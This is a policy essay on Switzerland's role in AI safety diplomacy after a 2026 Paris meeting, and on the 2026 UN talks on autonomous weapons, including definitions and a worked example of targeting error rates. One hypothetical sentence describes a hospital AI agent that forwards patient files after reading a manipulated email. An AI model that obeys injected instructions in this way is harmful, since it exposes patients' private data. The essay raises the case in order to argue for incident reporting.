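On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, showed how quickly a well-connected host can act by bringing together about fifty participants, some by video link, to discuss the security risks of AI. They included the leaders of Britain, Canada and Japan, the US treasury secretary, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

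The meeting produced the Paris call on AI safety and security. Its signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models, particularly for risks of cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Developers also promise to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems and to have a way of shutting them down. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.

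Switzerland was not among the first signatories. The six states on the list from the Canadian prime minister's office are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and four non-governmental organisations also signed, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026). Britain, Japan and the United States attended the meeting but are not on the list. Switzerland does not appear among the participating states either, although it hosts the next AI summit.

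The French announcement contained no timetable and no sanctions, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out, so the call may end up like the Paris statement of 2025. But the call is more specific and remains open to new signatories. Ten days after the meeting, the Federal Council said it was willing to accept the cross-party motion on extreme risks, which asks for much the same kind of independent evaluation. Signing the call would be an easy way for the Council to show it was serious, and the Geneva summit could then set a timetable.

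Switzerland will have competition in 2027, when the British government wants to put AI at the forefront of its G20 presidency and use it to advance international standards. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but not Switzerland. If Britain and Switzerland coordinated, states could settle technical questions in Geneva in June and take the political ones to the G20 later in the year.

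### Does neutrality make a mediator?

Rösti sees Switzerland as a neutral mediator that can give good advice, yet he also says the Americans will not wait for it. These remarks are compatible, because a mediator does not need the parties to follow its advice, but they must want an agreement and have some reason not to arrange it alone. Diplo, the Geneva foundation behind Digital Watch, argues that Switzerland has a high "trust capital" and could promote the principle of "trust but verify". A neutral country might be useful for verification. American and Chinese developers are unlikely to let the other country's institutes test their newest models, but both might send experts to Geneva to compare methods on an older model with public weights.

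It is uncertain whether the two governments want such an agreement. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) finds them moving further apart. Governments that want to talk about AI can also do so elsewhere. Macron attracted an American cabinet member and the chief executives of leading laboratories, although France is not neutral, belongs to the G7 and promotes its own AI company, Mistral. He had a head of state's access to other leaders, and Switzerland's rotating presidency gives only limited access of this kind.

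Switzerland is not neutral on every question about AI either. It spoke for the Freedom Online Coalition on human rights, an issue on which the EU and the Group of 77 are far apart. It also wants the summit to promote the country to AI companies, so a government that favours strict rules may wonder whether the host would risk offending them. In Strasbourg, some participants doubted the neutrality of the Swiss chair for similar reasons. These interests do not disqualify Switzerland, since every possible host has some, but they mean other states will judge its neutrality by the draft it proposes.

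Hosting therefore gives Switzerland some influence over which questions states discuss and how precisely they answer them, but hardly any over whether the United States or China accepts limits on its own developers. Neutrality probably helps most with routine technical matters, such as the format of an incident report, where no state loses face by accepting a Swiss proposal.

### Results that someone could check in 2028

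A summit declaration that promises to "foster trust" cannot fail. The members of parliament behind the cross-party motion asked for verifiable results, and a result is verifiable only if the text states who will do what by when. By June 2028, an outsider could check the following with little more than an internet connection:

- **Joint tests:** At least three national institutes have tested the same model by the same method and published their results, including any disagreements.
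- **Access before release:** Named developers have given named institutes access to each new frontier model for an agreed number of weeks. The institutes publish the dates.
- **Incident reports:** Each participating state has named an office that receives reports of serious AI incidents, and publishes how many it has received and shared.
- **Public repository:** The collection of test results promised in Paris exists and contains results for models that are still in use.
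- **A secretariat:** An office in Geneva has staff and funding for at least three years, and has reported on every promise made at the summit.

The incident reports would be the easiest to agree on, because no state would have to give up a model or accept foreign inspectors. If an AI agent at a Lausanne hospital forwarded patient files after reading a manipulated email, the Swiss office could warn its counterparts the same day, and hospitals in Lyon or Milan using the same agent could switch off its access to outside addresses. Access to models before release would do more about extreme risks, and it is a good reason to invite the developers' chief executives to the main meeting.

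States could still meet these targets without making anyone safer, for example by filling the repository with tests of obsolete models. The summit text should therefore name a person or institute, preferably from outside Switzerland, to do the checking and report in time for the summit in the United Arab Emirates.

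## What Swiss security research says about military AI

The UN's Global Dialogue excludes military AI, and the Council of Europe's convention exempts national defence. States therefore discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026 a Swiss ambassador chaired the conference that decided how these talks should continue. Three Swiss institutes study AI as a matter of foreign and security policy, two of them with substantial federal funding. But there is little public evidence that their research changed what Swiss diplomats say about autonomous weapons.

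### Three institutes and their ties to the government

The Center for Security Studies (CSS) gets most of its funding from ETH Zurich and from agreements with the federal defence department, for which it writes studies. In 2019 its researchers Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Andreas Wenger proposed that Switzerland host a politically neutral centre for basic AI research, because they feared that a few states and companies would control the technology. That year their colleague Niklas Masuhr drew attention to military uses of AI that are less visible than autonomous weapons, such as analysing intelligence and organising supplies.

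The federal government founded the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) in 1995 and still pays most of its budget, although more than fifty states belong to the foundation that runs it. Jean-Marc Rickli, who leads the centre's work on emerging risks, argued in 2019 that AI could destabilise nuclear deterrence by favouring the attacker. In 2024 he and Federico Mantellassi compared claims about AI, drones and other new technologies with events in the war in Ukraine.

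Officials commission studies from the CSS and attend courses at the GCSP, so both have better access to the government than most think tanks. But their researchers may hesitate to criticise the department that helps fund their work.

The think tank foraus is an association that relies on volunteers, members' fees and grants. foraus (2019) collected ideas for a Swiss AI strategy together with swissnex, the federal network for science and innovation abroad, in a project supported by Engagement Migros, a fund of the retailer Migros. At workshops in San Francisco and Zurich, researchers, entrepreneurs, engineers and officials came up with 23 proposals, including a tax on robots, a label for safe "Swiss AI", a global pool of open data, and a robot that would join the Federal Council in 2026. The organisers planned to send the list to the federal working group on AI.

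None of the 23 proposals was about weapons, but a volunteer raised the subject in *Regulation lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a short post on foraus's crowdsourcing platform, Policy Kitchen. The volunteer warned that software could carry out an automated genocide, wondered in brackets whether that was too dystopian, and asked whether humanitarian law needed extending. Governments in Geneva are divided on that last question.

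### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A remotely operated drone is not autonomous if its operator selects the targets and decides when to attack them. Autonomous weapons do not have to use AI.

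Outsiders often can't tell whether a person approved an attack. Activists say that drones capable of striking targets independently are already deployed in a few conflict zones, as reported in AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). But in August 2026 the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) could not confirm that anyone had ever used such a weapon, according to Burkhalter (2026), in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?*

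A group of government experts (GGE) held 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 on possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). According to an automatic UN transcript, the chair clarified the definition before the group adopted its report in September 2026. The chair said the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A system is autonomous if officers give it a class of targets and it chooses among them. The chair contrasted this with an attack on a specific group that the officers have identified themselves, such as one enemy formation.

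Many states want a two-tier approach that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The draft in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), for example, would ban the use of weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, including those whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. For all others, states should limit the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also be able to deactivate a weapon in time, and the weapon should not significantly change its own mission, for instance by learning during the flight.

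### A munition that looks for tanks

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and dives into it. Suppose a commander sends one over farmland to destroy enemy tanks. It compares each vehicle's outline with stored shapes and attacks the first match. The munition is autonomous because its software selects the vehicle, even though the commander chose the class of targets. It would still be autonomous if it had a second mode that required her to confirm each strike, because the definition depends on what the munition can do.

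Suppose there are 20 tanks and 400 civilian vehicles in the area. The software recognises 95% of the tanks but also mistakes 1% of the civilian vehicles, perhaps excavators, for tanks:

| | Tanks that match | Civilian vehicles that match | Civilian share of matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tanks present | 19 | 4 | 17% |
| 18 tanks have left | 1.9 | 4 | 68% |

Limits on time and area matter because the commander's information becomes outdated. A ten-minute flight over a valley where scouts have just counted the tanks may be lawful, while a ten-hour flight over the same valley may not be, even though the software is equally accurate in both cases.

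A tank's shape also doesn't show whether its crew has surrendered and is therefore protected by law. An enemy could disguise a tank by attaching a frame to it, or build a decoy. The robustness proofs developed at ETH Zurich would be of limited help against such tricks.

### The Swiss position and the Red Cross's stricter rules

Switzerland starts from international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. According to FDFA's *Conventional weapons*, a page by the Swiss foreign ministry, Switzerland wants the CCW to prohibit autonomous weapons if

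- no one can reasonably predict their effects,
- no one can limit their impact as humanitarian law requires,
- armed forces cannot otherwise use them in accordance with that law, or
- no responsible commander can be held accountable for what they do.

The ministry does not oppose autonomy as such. It sees military advantages in it and says that autonomy should also improve compliance with the law. For example, a loitering munition could break off its attack when a school bus approaches, which an artillery shell cannot do.

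An explicit ban would be useful even though humanitarian law already forbids weapons that cannot comply with it, because states interpret that law differently. In September 2026, Austria told other governments that it wanted to avoid "a myriad of national approaches", according to an automatic transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A common text would also give an army's lawyers a rule to cite before the army buys a weapon.

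The ICRC wants the new rules to go beyond existing law. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two additions: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule that autonomous weapons may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Three versions of the munition show the difference:

| What the munition looks for | Under the Swiss criteria | Under the ICRC's proposal |
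|---|---|---|
| Tanks | Legal if its effects are predictable and limited | Legal under similar conditions |
| Buses that may be carrying soldiers | Depends on the circumstances | Illegal |
| People | Depends on the circumstances | Illegal |

The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops and then returns to civilian use before the strike. It also finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon could target people without significant risk to the wounded, those surrendering and civilians. It warns that police forces, armed groups or criminals could acquire such weapons.

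The ICRC's rules would be easier to check, because an inspector could look at which targets the software is designed to recognise. To apply the Swiss criteria, the inspector would also need to know where, when and how the army intended to use the munition. However, the ICRC's rules would forbid some attacks that might be lawful, such as one on soldiers at a remote base with no civilians nearby. Switzerland could support both rules without giving up its own approach, since the ICRC presents them as a supplement to humanitarian law.

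Switzerland prefers a definition of autonomous weapons that is broad with respect to lethality. In September 2025, it was among the states that considered the word "lethal" unnecessary, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Humanitarian law also protects people from injury and civilian property from destruction, so the rules should cover a munition that sets fire to an empty farm even if nobody dies.

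### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block an agreement. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia and the United States used this power to insist on changes that weakened the experts' report before its adoption in September. The final version no longer refers to the weapons' design and development, to ethical considerations, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These cuts also weakened the Swiss position, because an army that does not have to test a weapon's reliability may not know whether its effects are predictable.

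In its *Déclaration de la Suisse* (2025), Switzerland called for negotiations once the experts had finished their work, and considered the CCW the best place for them. *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2026), from Italy's disarmament delegation, confirms that the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni then chaired the preparatory committee. He also chaired the review conference of 16 to 20 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations there. Switzerland was not one of them, perhaps because its ambassador had to mediate.

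The conference ended after four in the morning on 21 November. The member states agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument, but they did not agree on a mandate to negotiate and left open whether the instrument will be binding. Thöni said some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that the experts may recommend making the instrument a binding protocol, but adopting one would again require consensus.

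A clear majority of states supported binding rules, though counts differ. Human Rights Watch counted 70 CCW members in favour of negotiations in September, or 55% of the total. Farge (2026) reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The ICRC cites 163 states that backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, but a vote there is a weaker commitment.

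Thöni called the agreement a significant achievement, and a diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Farge it "could have been much worse". That seems fair for a conference that Russia could have blocked completely. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure had already forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. The dispute also prevented the conference from reviewing how states apply the CCW, although Switzerland had hoped for a review of the rules on incendiary weapons. Like Thomas Schneider in Strasbourg, the Swiss chair could help states reach an agreement but could not make the largest ones accept strict rules.

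Some observers want supporters of the ICRC's rules to negotiate outside the CCW if talks there fail, as states did for the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The supporters could then adopt the rules without Russian consent, but Russia and the United States would probably not join. By 2028 Switzerland may have to choose between a strict treaty without the main producers and a weak text that includes them.

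### What neutrality permits

The Hague Conventions of 1907 forbid a neutral state from supplying weapons to countries at war. They allow private companies to do so, but a neutral state that restricts such exports must treat both sides equally. Neutrality therefore affects which exports Switzerland can permit, but it does not limit how autonomous a weapon may be.

AI makes export controls harder because much of it is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Software that recognises tanks may originally have been developed to count lorries on a motorway. Switzerland requires export licences for dual-use goods on lists that exporting countries have agreed on. This works reasonably well for special sensors or complete targeting systems, but badly for general image recognition, because the controls largely exempt software that is already public, and anyone can download a model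 with public weights.

Swiss neutrality rules out joining NATO but allows joint research with it. Switzerland has belonged to the alliance's Partnership for Peace since 1996 and takes part in its cyber defence centre in Tallinn. Joint research on recognising disguised vehicles could help the Swiss army defend itself, but a NATO member could use the results in a war in which Switzerland is neutral. Research on testing weapons carries less of this risk. It would also fit the foreign ministry's support for standard methods to check whether weapons comply with the law.

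Much of the Swiss army's publicly known work on AI concerns computer networks. Digital Watch's *Switzerland advances National Cyberstrategy implementation* mentions AI-supported cyberdefence and a fellowship at the Cyber-Defence Campus, a federal centre that connects the defence department with universities. The army could also buy loitering munitions for self-defence without violating Swiss neutrality. But it would mainly use them on Swiss territory, so if the software mistook an excavator for a tank, it would hit Swiss civilian property. The government therefore has a practical reason to insist on reliable weapons, even if other states refuse to do so.

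### From a study to an official position

The dates make it hard to argue that the three institutes shaped the Swiss position. Switzerland had already presented its approach, based on compliance with humanitarian law, in a working paper in 2016, three years before the CSS and foraus publications of 2019. In August 2024 Thöni (2024), in *Remarks by the Swiss delegation*, was still calling for a ban on weapons that cannot comply with international law. The main change was procedural. Switzerland came out in favour of negotiations, as did many other states.

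Public sources also show little involvement by the institutes in the talks. The documents and side events that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists for the experts' 2026 meetings include contributions from the ICRC, the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and Stop Killer Robots, but none from the CSS, the GCSP or foraus. The foreign ministry's page on conventional weapons links to a study by SIPRI, which has used Swiss contributions for its work on human control, and to one by the American Stimson Center, but to none by the three Swiss institutes. The institutes may have advised diplomats in private, and former GCSP students may have attended the talks, but outsiders cannot verify such influence.

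The most likely example of this research influencing policy is outside the weapons talks. ICAIN, the computing network that the foreign ministry and the two technical universities presented in 2024, resembles the neutral research centre that Fischer and Wenger had proposed five years earlier. The CSS belongs to one of those universities, so a connection is plausible. But many people had suggested a "CERN for AI", so the resemblance doesn't prove that the ministry took the idea from Fischer and Wenger's study.

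The Swiss Federal Council's *Arms Control and Disarmament Strategy* for 2022 to 2025 cites by number the request from the National Council's security committee that it fulfils, so anyone can trace the policy back to parliament.

Tracing a policy to research would require similar documents. Suppose the CSS published a study in 2027 recommending that Switzerland support the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ministry's earlier papers would show that it had not supported the ban before. If its next submission to the experts included the ban, and an internal memo cited the study as a reason, there would be strong evidence that the study influenced the ministry. Without the memo, the ICRC's own lobbying would explain the change equally well. The institutes could make this easier to check by publishing their dated advice to the government, and the ministry could do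 so by naming the studies it used for its next proposal.
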